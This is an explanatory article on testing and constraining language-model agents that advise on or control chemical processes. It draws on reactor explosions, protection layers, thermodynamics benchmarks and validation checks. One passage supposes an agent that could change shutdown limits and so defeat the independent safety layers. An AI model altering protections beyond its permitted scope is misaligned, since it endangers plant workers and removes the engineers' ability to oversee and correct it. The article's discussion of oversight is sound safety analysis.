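# Grounding language-model agents in physical laws for chemical processes, and why they are not left to decide alone

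## Chemical plants, language-model agents and the physical laws that bind them

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses actions and receives their results. In chemical engineering, an action might be searching the literature, running a simulation or setting a new temperature for a reactor. Engineers are testing such agents for designing processes, diagnosing faults and adjusting running plants. Nothing inside a general model forces its text to obey the physical laws that govern a plant. Physical grounding means tying that text to physical laws and plant measurements, so that other software can correct or reject a proposal that breaks those laws.

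Experts disagree about how much such an agent should be allowed to decide alone. In *Multi-agent systems for chemical engineering*, a review from Delft University of Technology, Rupprecht, Gao and colleagues (2026) call general-purpose language models "unsuitable as fully autonomous decision-makers in this domain" because they hallucinate, producing confident but false output, and lack grounding in physical laws. The Delft group did not test this itself. It cites two earlier articles for the claim that physically invalid output is frequent, and the systems it surveys date from 2024 and 2025. Len Vermillion, editor of the trade magazine Control, similarly writes in *Let's get physical AI* that language models and agents have no inherent grasp of why a distillation column cannot violate its mass balances, but still calls autonomous operation "the ultimate destination" for the industry.

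### What a reactor has to obey

On November 12, 2024, workers at a caramel-coloring factory in Louisville, Kentucky, were heating sugar syrup in a steel vessel called Reactor 6. Coils inside it carried either steam or cooling water. The sugar gave off heat and carbon dioxide as it decomposed, and a vent valve at the top released gas to hold the pressure steady. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the afternoon's events in *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026).

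Conservation of mass applies to the carbon dioxide: whatever the reaction makes must either leave through the vent or stay in the vessel. If the vent shuts while the reaction continues, gas accumulates and the pressure rises. Conservation of energy gives a similar account for heat:

m·c·dT/dt = Q(reaction) + Q(steam) − U·A·(T − T(coolant)) − Q(vapor)

On the left side, m is the mass of syrup, c is its heat capacity and dT/dt is the rate at which its temperature T changes. The right side is the heat from the reaction and the steam, minus the heat that the coils and the escaping vapor remove. U·A measures how readily heat passes through the coils.

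The coil term depends on a temperature difference because, under the second law of thermodynamics, heat flows unaided only from hotter to colder. An energy balance alone does not detect violations of this law. For example, a design that uses steam condensing at 110 °C to heat a liquid to 120 °C can satisfy the energy balance but is physically impossible.

Phase equilibrium determines how a substance divides between liquid and vapor. Pure water in a sealed vessel at 150 °C reaches nearly five times atmospheric pressure, and no one can set the temperature and pressure of boiling water independently. Opening a vent cools the water because the escaping vapor carries heat away, and closing the vent stops this cooling.

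The danger comes from how reaction rates rise with temperature. The rate constant k follows the Arrhenius equation, k = k₀·exp(−E/RT), where k₀ is a constant of the reaction, E its activation energy, R the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. If a reaction has an activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole (an illustration, not a measurement from Louisville), warming it from 150 to 160 °C almost doubles its rate and the heat it releases. Coils fed with water at 30 °C remove only about 8 percent more heat, since the temperature difference grows from 120 to 130 degrees. Above some temperature, the reaction releases heat faster than the coils can remove it, and the mixture heats itself faster and faster, which engineers call thermal runaway.

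At 2:39 p.m. the vent valve on Reactor 6 stuck shut. A minute later the programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer running the batch, commanded it to open, but it stayed shut. Steam kept heating the syrup until 2:47, when the temperature passed its target of 300 °F (149 °C) and the PLC switched to cooling water. The temperature and pressure still rose. The emergency relief system opened at 2:54, and the pressure dipped, then rose again. At 2:57 the vessel burst, after reaching more than three times its maximum allowable pressure. The blast killed two people in a control room 40 feet away. According to the CSB, the relief system would have needed to be four times larger to prevent the rupture.

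An earlier accident, at a Florida fuel-additive plant in 2007, developed faster. The agency reported in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) that at 1:23 p.m. an operator had a colleague phone the owners about a cooling problem, and that the reactor exploded at 1:33, killing four people. An unwanted second reaction began above 390 °F, slightly above the normal production temperature, according to the trade magazine EHS Today.

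People and conventional controllers ran both plants. Once the reaction was producing heat faster than the cooling could remove it, no new target temperature could have brought either vessel under control, so an error in a plant can be irreversible. The Louisville managers did not know that their sugar ingredient could decompose violently when heated in a closed vessel, which is a fact about one mixture rather than a law of physics. Tests in 2012 on a different recipe at the same site had shown similar behavior, but nobody used the results when sizing the relief system for Reactor 6. An agent that can state the laws of thermodynamics would also need that kind of local knowledge.

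### The layers that run and protect a plant

A setpoint is the temperature, pressure, level or flow that a controller is set to hold. Regulatory control is the set of fast automatic loops that keep these variables at their setpoints. Most of the loops use PID controllers, which move a valve according to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Before the failure, the PLC on Reactor 6 had adjusted the vent valve for 16 minutes to keep the pressure at its setpoint.

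Supervisory control is the slower layer, in which an operator or software chooses the setpoints. One common method is model predictive control (MPC), which uses a mathematical model of the process to compute the best next moves within stated limits.

The protective layers act when control fails. An alarm alerts the operator to a problem that needs a response. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and shuts equipment down when a limit is passed, whatever the control system is doing. Purdue University's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training* describes one for a distillation column, in which three sensors measure the pressure. If two of them read too high, the logic closes two valves to cut off the heater, though either valve alone would be enough. Relief valves and rupture disks open mechanically when the pressure reaches a fixed value.

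Engineers estimate the combined protection by multiplication. In the Purdue University material, a control loop fails about once in ten years, an operator fails to respond properly to an alarm one time in ten, and a spring-loaded relief valve in clean service fails one time in a hundred. If the relief valve is the only backup for a pressure loop on the column, the expected frequency of an explosion is 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or once in a thousand years. The target in the example is once in 100,000 years, so a safety instrumented system has to reduce the frequency by another factor of 100.

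The multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in its guidance *Control systems*, therefore asks for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of the control system. It assumes the same typical figure for operators, one failure in ten, and allows at best one in a hundred where a site takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Under the Purdue training, an operator's response counts as a layer only if about 20 minutes remain before conditions become hazardous. At Louisville, the explosion came 18 minutes after the valve failed.

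Engineers also assign a plant's computers and devices to numbered levels by how close they are to the equipment. This scheme, called the Purdue model, originated at Purdue University in the early 1990s, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organization. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, uses these levels to sort AI applications.

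| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers such as PLCs | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or help maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process or line, including operator screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian, a database of past measurements | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
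| 4–5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and agents for business workflows; analysis of plant data |

CISA notes that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. A language-model agent that writes setpoints would act on the lower levels of this table.

### From chatbot to agent

Ramos, Collison and White (2024), in *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry*, describe agents as language models with a broader set of tools for interacting with their surroundings. Agents work in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, and instead of returning text to a person as a chatbot does, it outputs the name of one tool and the inputs for it. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then picks another tool or stops.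 An agent asked why a reactor is warming might fetch the last hour of temperatures, run a heat balance and report that the cooling flow has fallen.

The most useful tool in this field is often a process simulator, software that solves the material, energy and equilibrium equations of a process. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular plant that is kept up to date with the plant's measurements. Designers can also add a validator, a program that accepts or rejects each of the language model's proposals by fixed rules or by simulation. Reprompting sends a rejected proposal back to the model with the reason and asks for another.

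Tools give the model better information, but the model can still misinterpret it. Rupprecht and colleagues cite a pharmaceutical-engineering chatbot in which hallucinations spread significantly even though it retrieved its facts from a structured database.

The harm an agent's mistake can do depends on the agent's job. Answering questions carries the least risk, because an engineer can check a doubtful answer before using it. Designing offline means drawing up or simulating a process that is not running. In *From Text to Simulation*, for example, Tian, Du and colleagues built a team of agents that turns written descriptions into process simulations. A bad design wastes time, but it becomes dangerous only if it passes every later review.

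When an agent advises a control-room operator, a person still makes each change but may have only minutes to judge the advice. If the agent writes setpoints itself, the controllers adjust the plant to match them. Researchers can test this on simulated plants such as the Tennessee Eastman process, published in 1993, which they use to compare control and fault-diagnosis methods. The review article *AI in chemical engineering* (2026) reports that autonomous operation of real equipment remains largely at the research stage.

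### What the surveyed systems did

The Delft survey covers ten multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles pass work to one another. Most did offline work or answered questions. Three produced process diagrams or gathered the information for them, and a chain of six agents suggested improvements to existing diagrams. Another system set bounds on a process's operating variables, then used a simulator to look for good values. Two answered questions, one on process engineering in general and the other on pharmaceuticals, and one ran quantum-chemistry calculations.

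The remaining two came closer to running a process. One chose setpoints for a plant that separates gas from oil. An agent arguing for low cost debated an agent arguing for low emissions, a third agent picked a setpoint, and a simulation of the plant ran with it. The other controlled temperature on an Arduino lab, a small bench kit of heaters and sensors.

According to the review's table, six of the ten had no human oversight built in. The review's text lists only five, omitting the pharmaceutical chatbot, which answers a person's questions anyway. Most of the six handled documents or simulations and none ran a production plant, which makes the lack of oversight less alarming. But the six included the setpoint chooser and the temperature controller, the two designs that most resembled plant operation. The Delft group seems to have taken a firmer position on oversight since its preprint. In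 the preprint, Rupprecht, Gao and colleagues (2025) described multi-agent systems as a natural framework for complex chemical-engineering work. In the published version, they describe only systems with a human in the loop that way.

### Automatic control and autonomous language models

Chemical plants already rely on machines that act without human approval, and none of this is an objection to that. No person approved each movement of the vent valve on Reactor 6, and a safety instrumented system could not do its job if it had to wait for approval. CISA counts the rule-based logic in industrial controllers, along with a class of safety instrumented systems, as AI that does not learn from data.

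A language model has more freedom to choose its actions than a PID loop, and its choices are harder to predict. A PID loop typically reads one measurement and moves one valve by a fixed formula, so engineers can calculate its response before the plant starts. A language model can choose any action that its tools allow. Its developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same readings may not produce the same decision twice. The Delft review rejects full autonomy for language models, in which the model's choice would take effect in the plant without a person approving it.

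Fixed rules can also miss danger. After the vent closed at Louisville, the pressure rose, but the PLC kept the steam on for eight minutes because the temperature was still below its setpoint. An agent that reads all the measurements together might have detected the problem, and this ability is a large part of its appeal. How much harm an agent could do depends on which protections remain outside its control. If it can change only setpoints, the safety instrumented system and the relief valves still work as before. If it could also change the shutdown limits, a single error might defeat both control and protection, and engineers could no longer treat the layers as independent and multiply their failure rates.

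## Testing what a language model knows about physics

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits of a number. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it gives high probability to the tokens that came next in a huge body of writing. That writing includes textbooks, so a model can usually produce the energy balance of a turbine on request. But no step in generating the text adds up the energy entering and leaving the turbine and rejects numbers that don't balance.

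A process simulator treats the same balance as an equation. It adjusts the unknowns until the two sides match within a small tolerance, and reports an error if they never do.

In *THERMOQA*, a test of engineering thermodynamics (Düzkar, 2026), models occasionally gave a turbine's work output that did not match the enthalpies they had just written down. Enthalpy is, roughly, the energy that a flowing fluid carries, and the work from a well-insulated turbine equals the enthalpy going in minus the enthalpy coming out. Suppose a model writes 3,200 kJ/kg in, 2,400 kJ/kg out and 860 kJ/kg of work (invented figures). Each number looks plausible, but the enthalpies differ by only 800 kJ/kg, so the answer creates 60 kJ from nothing for every kilogram of steam.

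The property values may also be wrong. A model without tools has no program for calculating enthalpy from temperature and pressure, so it relies mostly on figures and patterns from its training text. Random sampling makes the values vary from run to run. Developers can reduce the randomness, but the model may then repeat the same wrong value. Newer models make fewer errors because they write out their reasoning at length before answering and catch some of their mistakes. But they generate these checks the same way they generate answers, so the checks can also be wrong.

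### Predicting well without the law

A small model whose training data researchers control allows a cleaner test of whether a model can pick up a physical law simply by learning to predict. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is exact.

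A model that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should need little further training to predict the force on each planet, since F = G·m₁·m₂/r² depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. Vafa's group trained the model further on examples of true forces, then searched for the formula that best described its output. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. None was Newton's, and one was the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

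The group also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the true force at 10 of 450 points on an orbit and asked them to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. This is weaker evidence because the prompt did not label the numbers as forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the experiment's design. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with a separate token for each, so the model had to learn which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. They also added noise during training to keep small errors from accumulating until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They then varied how many past positions they gave the model. With 100 positions, its internal values encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly, but the force only roughly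 (R² of about 0.9). With two positions, they encoded the force almost exactly (0.999). Two successive positions give a planet's location and velocity, which is all that Newton's law requires.

A transformer can represent a physical law, but here it did so only after people who knew the law had built a hint of it into the design. The version that fitted ellipses predicted long orbits more accurately, so anyone choosing by prediction error would have picked it. Finding the force among a model's internal values also does not prove that the model would apply it to a new problem, which is what Vafa's group had tested.

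### Thermodynamics questions with computed answers

General language models have read far more physics than these small transformers, so they need a direct test. ThermoQA has 293 questions with numerical answers, in three tiers:

- 110 property lookups, such as the enthalpy of water at 5 MPa and 400 °C
- 101 questions on single components, such as a turbine, compressor or heat exchanger, each with 5 to 12 graded steps
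- 82 questions on whole cycles, such as a power plant or refrigerator, each with 15 to 60 graded steps

CoolProp, an open-source program for fluid properties, supplied the reference values for water and for R-134a, a common refrigerant. Düzkar used standard textbook polynomials for air. A step generally counted as correct if it was within 2 percent of the reference value, and final results such as efficiency carried more weight than the first lookups. Six models answered every question three times without tools.

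| Model | Property lookups (%) | Components (%) | Cycles (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.4 | 92.1 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.8 | 90.8 | 89.7 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.9 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.5 | 89.2 | 81.0 | 87.4 |
| Grok 4 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 80.4 | 87.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 73.0 |

Gemini was best at looking up properties but only third on cycles. In a preliminary trial, access to CoolProp raised lookup scores to nearly 100 percent but left cycle scores about the same, so a tool that supplies correct properties fixes only some of the errors.

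Some weak spots don't show up in the averages. On component questions about R-134a, all six models scored between 44 and 63 percent, compared with 75 to 98 percent for water. There were only ten such questions, but every model did badly on them. Düzkar attributes this to the training text, which contains many steam tables but little refrigerant data.

Most of the ten also involved compressors, and the models often multiplied by the efficiency when they should have divided. A real compressor needs more work than an ideal one, so an engineer divides the ideal work by the efficiency. Multiplying is correct for a turbine, which delivers less work than an ideal one. If the ideal work is 40 kJ/kg and the efficiency is 80 percent, the compressor needs 50 kJ/kg, but a model that multiplies gets 32 kJ/kg. The energy balance still closes, because the gas leaves with 32 kJ/kg more than it had on entering.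 But no insulated compressor can use less than the ideal work, so the answer breaks the second law.

Part of the low refrigerant score may be harmless. Enthalpy has no natural zero, so published tables for R-134a use different reference points. Models tended to give values based on a different reference point from the one the question specified. If a model does this consistently, every value shifts by the same amount, and the differences, which determine heat and work, are still right. But the difference will be wrong if an agent takes one value from memory and the other from plant software that uses a different reference point.

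Models' scores in the lookup tier varied most on supercritical water, from 45 percent for MiniMax to 89.5 percent for GPT-5.4. Above about 374 °C and 22 MPa, water no longer has separate liquid and vapor phases, and just beyond that point its properties change very steeply. In standard steam tables, its enthalpy at 25 MPa rises from roughly 1,850 kJ/kg at 375 °C to 2,580 kJ/kg at 400 °C. On a question about water at 402 °C and 25.3 MPa, where the true enthalpy is 2,585.8 kJ/kg, one model answered 1,887, which is about right for water some 25 degrees cooler. It apparently interpolated between memorized table entries.

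The error is 698.8 kJ/kg. In a heater with a flow of 10 kg/s, this makes the calculated heat flow too low by 6,988 kJ/s, or about 7 MW. If the water enters at 1,100 kJ/kg (an assumed figure), the heater needs 14.9 MW, but the model's value gives 7.9 MW. An engineer who checked only the form of the balance would miss the error.

ThermoQA's marking is lenient in places. Two programs read each answer, and a step counted if either reading was correct. The published rule also accepts any property value within 0.5 of the reference, whatever the unit. The specific volume of the supercritical water in that question is 0.006 m³/kg, so an answer of 0.4 would pass. Düzkar noticed this problem with efficiencies and tightened the rule for them. The models' true accuracy may therefore be somewhat lower than the figures in the table. Düzkar also discloses using Claude to help develop the test, on which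 a Claude model ranked first, although the scoring used fixed reference values.

Across the three runs, the standard deviation of a model's score in a tier ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points. This probably understates how much its answers would vary in a plant, because an average over about a hundred questions can stay almost constant while individual answers change between right and wrong.

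### An exam that o3 won and a quiz that it did not master

A year before ThermoQA, university staff in Kaiserslautern, Germany, gave OpenAI's o3 the thermodynamics exam that 90 of their students had just taken, and it outscored all of them. Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025), in *Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics*, report that o3 scored above 90 percent in each of three runs, while 58 percent of the students failed. In late 2024, the best model the group had tried scored 55 percent on an easier set of problems.

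Unlike ThermoQA, the exam gives most of its points for analyzing the problem and combining the right equations, and a student could in principle get an A without calculating any numbers. It is therefore good evidence that the model could choose and apply the laws, but weaker evidence that an engineer could use o3's figures. Loubet and colleagues accept that if their exam tests understanding, o3 understands thermodynamics. They add that nobody can guarantee that a language model's solution is correct, whereas their own rule-based solver can guarantee correctness for a narrow range of problems.

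The same model did less well on UTQA, a set of 50 multiple-choice questions about ideal gases. Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025), in *From Canonical to Complex*, gave it to 19 models. o3 scored highest, at 82 percent, below the 95 percent the researchers had set as the minimum for tutoring students unsupervised. The models averaged 67 percent on the 33 text questions and 32 percent on the 17 questions with a diagram, where guessing would give 25. o3 was an exception, with 76 percent on the diagram questions. The models could usually read the axes and describe the curves, but they made mistakes when connecting the picture to the physics, for instance when relating the area under a pressure-volume curve to work.

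Many models also made mistakes on fast, irreversible processes by using formulas for slow ones, even when the question made the speed clear. If a piston slowly compresses an insulated monatomic gas to half its volume, the absolute temperature rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), for example from 300 K to 476 K. If the piston does this in a millisecond, shock waves turn extra work into heat and the gas ends up hotter than 476 K. Using the slow formula here underestimates the temperature, which is dangerous if the vessel has a temperature limit.

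### Violations by a model that had the rules in its prompt

Reminding the model of the laws might help. In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.5 to write programs that predict how rubber, brain tissue and pig skin respond to stretching and shearing. The prompt listed nine physical conditions. For example, a material must not produce net energy when it is stretched and returns to its original shape, and stretched rubber must not store negative energy. The researchers then tested each program numerically over a wide range of deformations.

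Opus 4.7, working alone, wrote programs that met all the physical conditions in 90 percent of cases. Kimi K2.5 did so in 47 percent. The researchers had chosen a type of program that satisfies most of the conditions automatically when implemented correctly, so the invalid programs came largely from faulty implementation, even though the prompt included the rules.

Adding a second agent to inspect each program raised the valid share to 95 percent for Opus and 60 percent for Kimi. Each group had roughly 120 programs, so the gain for Opus was about six programs. The Opus inspector also rejected programs far too readily. Of the rejected programs that the researchers tested, 97 percent were valid. Letting the inspector run the numerical tests raised Kimi's share to 83 percent, but Opus's share fell slightly, to 93 percent. The researchers had told the inspector to run the tests only when it was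 unsure, and it sometimes made confident mistakes without running them.

These percentages can be too high but not too low, because a failed test proves a violation, while a passed test means only that none appeared in the sampled deformations.

### Results from late 2026

Developers have since released stronger models. *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language* (Semakin, Losev and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 older and newer models on a task that textbooks rarely spell out. Each model received the atomic coordinates of 30 shapes that the same molecule can take and had to rank the shapes by energy. A score of 0 means a random ranking and 1 means a perfect one. Models from 2024 and early 2025 mostly scored near 0. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 0.67 and Claude Opus 5 reached 0.61, with no tools. A conventional physics-based program, the MMFF94 force field,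 scored 0.93.

As Semakin and colleagues point out, the remaining errors tend to occur where human intuition also fails, so a chemist reviewing the answers could easily make the same mistakes. Chemists know that hydrogen bonds within a molecule usually stabilize it, and in 715 of the 805 pairs where the two shapes had different numbers of these bonds, the shape with more was the more stable one. In the other 90 pairs, strain elsewhere in the molecule outweighed the bonds. GPT-6 Astra scored −0.72 on those 90, meaning it put about 86 percent of them in the wrong order, and most of the strong models did worse. The models' explanations often mentioned the strain but got its size wrong.

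Another test changes the laws of physics so that models can't rely on memory. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), models explore settings with altered physics and must report what has changed, with evidence. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7 percent of cases and the other 11 models in none. Claude Opus 5 described the altered laws correctly in 16.7 percent of cases, but its reports never met the standard for evidence. A similar problem arises in industry, because every plant has behavior that no textbook describes, such as the decomposition of the sugar mixture at Louisville.

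Practical design is also still hard for language models. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) sets 26 engineering tasks, and GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each met the engineering pass criteria on five of them. GPT-6 Astra produced a valid design, meaning one that obeyed the constraints, on all 16 of the pure design tasks, but only two were good enough to pass.

### Knowing a law and being bound by it

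There is now strong evidence that general models know the laws of physics, which contradicts one reading of the Delft review's claim that they lack grounding in those laws. In late 2024 the best model in the Kaiserslautern tests earned about half the points on advanced problems. Within months o3 had beaten every student, and in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.6 percent on complete power and refrigeration cycles, which most engineers could not do from memory.

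Higher scores do not refute the claim if it means that nothing forces a model's output to obey physical laws. A model that scores higher violates the laws less often, but it can still violate them. This matters for an agent that acts repeatedly. An agent that chooses a setpoint every five minutes makes 288 choices a day. If 1 percent of them rest on a physical error, that is nearly three a day, and reducing the rate to 0.1 percent still leaves about two a week.

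An occasional error does not by itself disqualify a language model, because people's answers are not guaranteed to obey the laws of physics either. Operators miscalculate, and safety engineers assume that they fail to respond properly to one alarm in ten. But something else has to catch the model's errors, and two features of the test results make that harder than the average scores suggest. The errors cluster around unusual fluids, steep property changes and misleading rules of thumb, and Düzkar found that several of them persisted from run to run. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority answer would not remove a persistent error.

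Models' wrong answers also look complete. *PhysDox* (2026), which tests whether models can spot physically impossible plans for measuring signals from the body, gives an example in which a model recommended 500 samples per second for a muscle signal containing frequencies up to 500 Hz. The sampling theorem requires more than 1,000 samples per second, but the model confidently justified its choice as a way to save power. Models in that test tended to treat a complete procedure as a valid one. They trailed human experts by about twice as much on the constraints that the plan left most implicit as on those it stated.

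The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the Delft review's. Current models can answer a wide range of thermodynamics questions, and the best ones are usually right on well-posed questions about water or air. However, their answers are not guaranteed to be correct, and a model's overall score says little about its accuracy for a particular fluid at a particular pressure.

### Building a test for one's own process

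An engineer who wants that information has to test the model on the process itself, starting with its fluids. The questions should cover ammonia if the plant uses it for chilling, or the actual compositions of any mixture the plant distills. The reference answers should come from the property software that the plant's engineers already trust. Each question should state the units and the reference point for enthalpy, or the test will count differences in convention as errors in physics.

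The operating range should extend well beyond normal running, to startup, shutdown and the pressure at which the relief valve opens. Questions should be concentrated near phase boundaries, near the critical point and wherever a small change in temperature causes a large change in some property, rather than spaced evenly, because the worst errors are likely to be in these narrow regions. Values such as 25.3 MPa are better than round ones, since printed tables rarely list them.

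Using new numbers in the questions also reduces the risk that the model has already seen the answers. Searching for copied questions is less reliable because the result depends on how strict the matching is. When Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the 350 chemistry calculations in *QCBench* with other collections, the share that looked copied fell from 55 percent to 0.3 percent as they made the matching stricter. Many of the matches were stock phrases such as "calculate the number of".

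Some test questions should have no valid answer. For example, a request to heat a liquid to 120 °C with steam condensing at 110 °C tests whether the model recognizes that this is impossible or sizes the heat exchanger anyway. Questions should also be worded the way real operators would ask them. When Geißler and colleagues made their questions less clear without changing the physics, GPT-4o's score dropped from 52 to 40 percent.

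Asking for intermediate values helps because software can check them against one another. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) does this for models of electromechanical devices. It compares the electrical and mechanical power at a converter that neither stores nor loses energy, and rejects the device model if the two typically differ by more than 1 percent. The same check works for the heat given up and taken up in a heat exchanger. A violation should fail the whole answer. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), which tests models that read both images and text, deducts only 10 percent of the score for a solution that breaks the second law of thermodynamics. That penalty may be suitable for coursework but not for a chemical plant.

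Test tolerances should be based on the equipment's margin. Suppose a reaction releases 5 MW and the cooling system can remove 5.2 MW. If a model puts the heat release 2 percent too low and the cooling capacity 2 percent too high, both answers pass a 2 percent test, but together the errors slightly exceed the 0.2 MW margin. Each quantity also needs a tolerance suited to its size, because a fixed tolerance of 0.5 would accept every answer for specific volume.

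Three runs can expose a plainly inconsistent model, but they cannot show that a model is reliable. If a model has a constant chance p of failing each time, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate consistent with the results at 95 percent confidence. That rate is 63 percent for three clean runs, about 10 percent for 30, and about 1 percent for 300. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* limits the number of runs by starting with three and adding two more only when the verdict is unclear. That is sensible for comparing models, but an engineer who needs 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent needs about 300 clean runs.

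The test should report results separately for each fluid and region. A model that is right 99 percent of the time in normal operation but only 60 percent of the time near the relief pressure will still have an excellent average if most questions come from normal operation. The test also has to be repeated whenever the provider changes the model, because a new version with a higher general score may not be better on the plant's own fluids.

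## Checking a proposal against conservation laws, thermodynamics and stability

An agent can still make an error after 300 error-free runs on a plant's own fluids, so engineers also need to check each proposal as it arrives. Most of the laws that apply to a plant are equations. A program can calculate both sides and compare the difference with a tolerance, the largest difference that rounding or sensor noise could plausibly explain.

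The program itself has to decide whether a proposal passes. *Vibe Building* (2026) tested agents that design concrete structures. When a language model, rather than a fixed calculation, decided which designs to accept, most of the acceptances were false positives. Using a stronger model as the judge did not fix this.

### A cooled tank with three unknowns

A textbook reactor is simple enough to run every check by hand. Liquid containing a substance A flows into a stirred tank, A reacts and gives off heat, and a cooling jacket removes the heat. The teaching notebook *Exothermic Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor* takes these values from the process-control textbook by Seborg, Edgar, Mellichamp and Doyle:

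| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Flow in and out, q | 100 L/min |
| Volume, V | 100 L |
| Concentration of A in the feed, c(feed) | 1 mol/L |
| Feed temperature, T(feed) | 350 K |
| Coolant temperature, T(coolant) | 300 K |
| Heat capacity per liter, ρCp | 239 J/(L·K) |
| Heat released by the reaction, H | 50,000 J/mol |
| Heat transfer to the coolant, UA | 50,000 J/(min·K) |
| Rate constant, k | 7.2×10¹⁰·exp(−8750/T) per minute |

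*Simultaneous state and parameter estimation* (2020) uses the same two numbers in the rate constant. Two balances describe the tank, one for the moles of A and one for heat:

V·dc/dt = q·(c(feed) − c) − V·k·c

ρCp·V·dT/dt = ρCp·q·(T(feed) − T) + H·V·k·c − UA·(T − T(coolant))

Here c is the concentration of A in the tank and T is the tank temperature. In steady operation neither changes with time, so both left sides are zero.

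At 350 K, k is 7.2×10¹⁰·exp(−25), or 1.00 per minute. The balance on A gives a concentration of 0.5 mol/L, so 50 mol/min react and release 2.5 MJ/min. The coolant removes 50,000 × (350 − 300) J/min, which is also 2.5 MJ/min. The feed enters at the tank's temperature and takes up no heat, so the energy balance closes.

With the equipment and the feed fixed, there are two equations and three unknowns: the concentration, the tank temperature and the coolant temperature. An agent can therefore choose only one of them. Engineers call the number of free choices the degrees of freedom. In *CRAFTS* (2026), agents set up process simulations, and a fixed program checks the degrees of freedom before it accepts an agent's proposed values. An agent that sets both the tank temperature and the coolant temperature has made one choice too many. The two values may still be consistent with the equations, as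 350 K and 300 K are, but only a calculation can show that.

### Units and ranges

A program needs the unit of every number it uses in an equation. The tank's UA is 50,000 J/(min·K), which equals 833 W/K. If the program reads the 50,000 as watts per kelvin, it overstates the cooling by a factor of 60. Checking dimensions won't reveal the mistake, because both units are energy per time per degree. The program should store the unit with each value and convert all values to one system before comparing them.

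A range check compares a value with what is plausible for its kind, and the textbook tank fails one. Its heat capacity is 0.239 J per gram per kelvin, while most ordinary liquids lie between about 1 and 4, and water is at 4.18. One joule is 0.239 calories, so the figure could come from a mix-up of units, or it may have been chosen to make the tank's temperature change quickly. The steady energy balance at 350 K can't show whether the value is right, because the feed and the tank are at the same temperature there and the heat capacity drops out.

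Measurement noise matters mostly near hard limits. A concentration can't be negative, but an analyzer with a standard deviation of 0.005 mol/L will sometimes read −0.003 mol/L on a sample that contains no A. The check should accept measured values up to two or three standard deviations beyond the limit, but reject any calculated value beyond it.

Rule-based checks can miss wrong values that look ordinary. *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) describes an open platform on which agents designed an ammonia plant as a set of linked files, checked by 466 rules. Schweidtmann, a co-author of the Delft review, then planted errors in the files. One reduced a pump's operating pressure from 3,100 to 310 kPa. The program reported that a drawing was out of date, but no rule flagged the pressure as wrong.

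### Mass balances with noisy meters

For any vessel, the mass that accumulates equals the mass that flows in minus the mass that flows out. The check needs a flow meter on every pipe, the density of each stream and a level gauge, since a rising level accounts for some of the difference between inflow and outflow. If 100 L/min flows into a tank and the level and density stay constant, 100 L/min must flow out.

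Real meters never agree exactly. If each of the two has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 L/min, the variances add, and the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 L/min. When noise is the only cause, the difference is less than 2.8 L/min (1.96 standard deviations) 95 percent of the time.

A tolerance of 2.8 L/min gives a false alarm in one check out of 20, or about 14 a day for an agent that acts every five minutes. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, adjust the threshold for the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among n tests at α, they set the tail probability for each test to ½·[1 − (1 − α)^(1/n)]. For a 5 percent chance over the day's 288 checks, the threshold rises to about 3.75 standard deviations, or 5.3 L/min, so the tank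 could lose 5 percent of its flow unnoticed.

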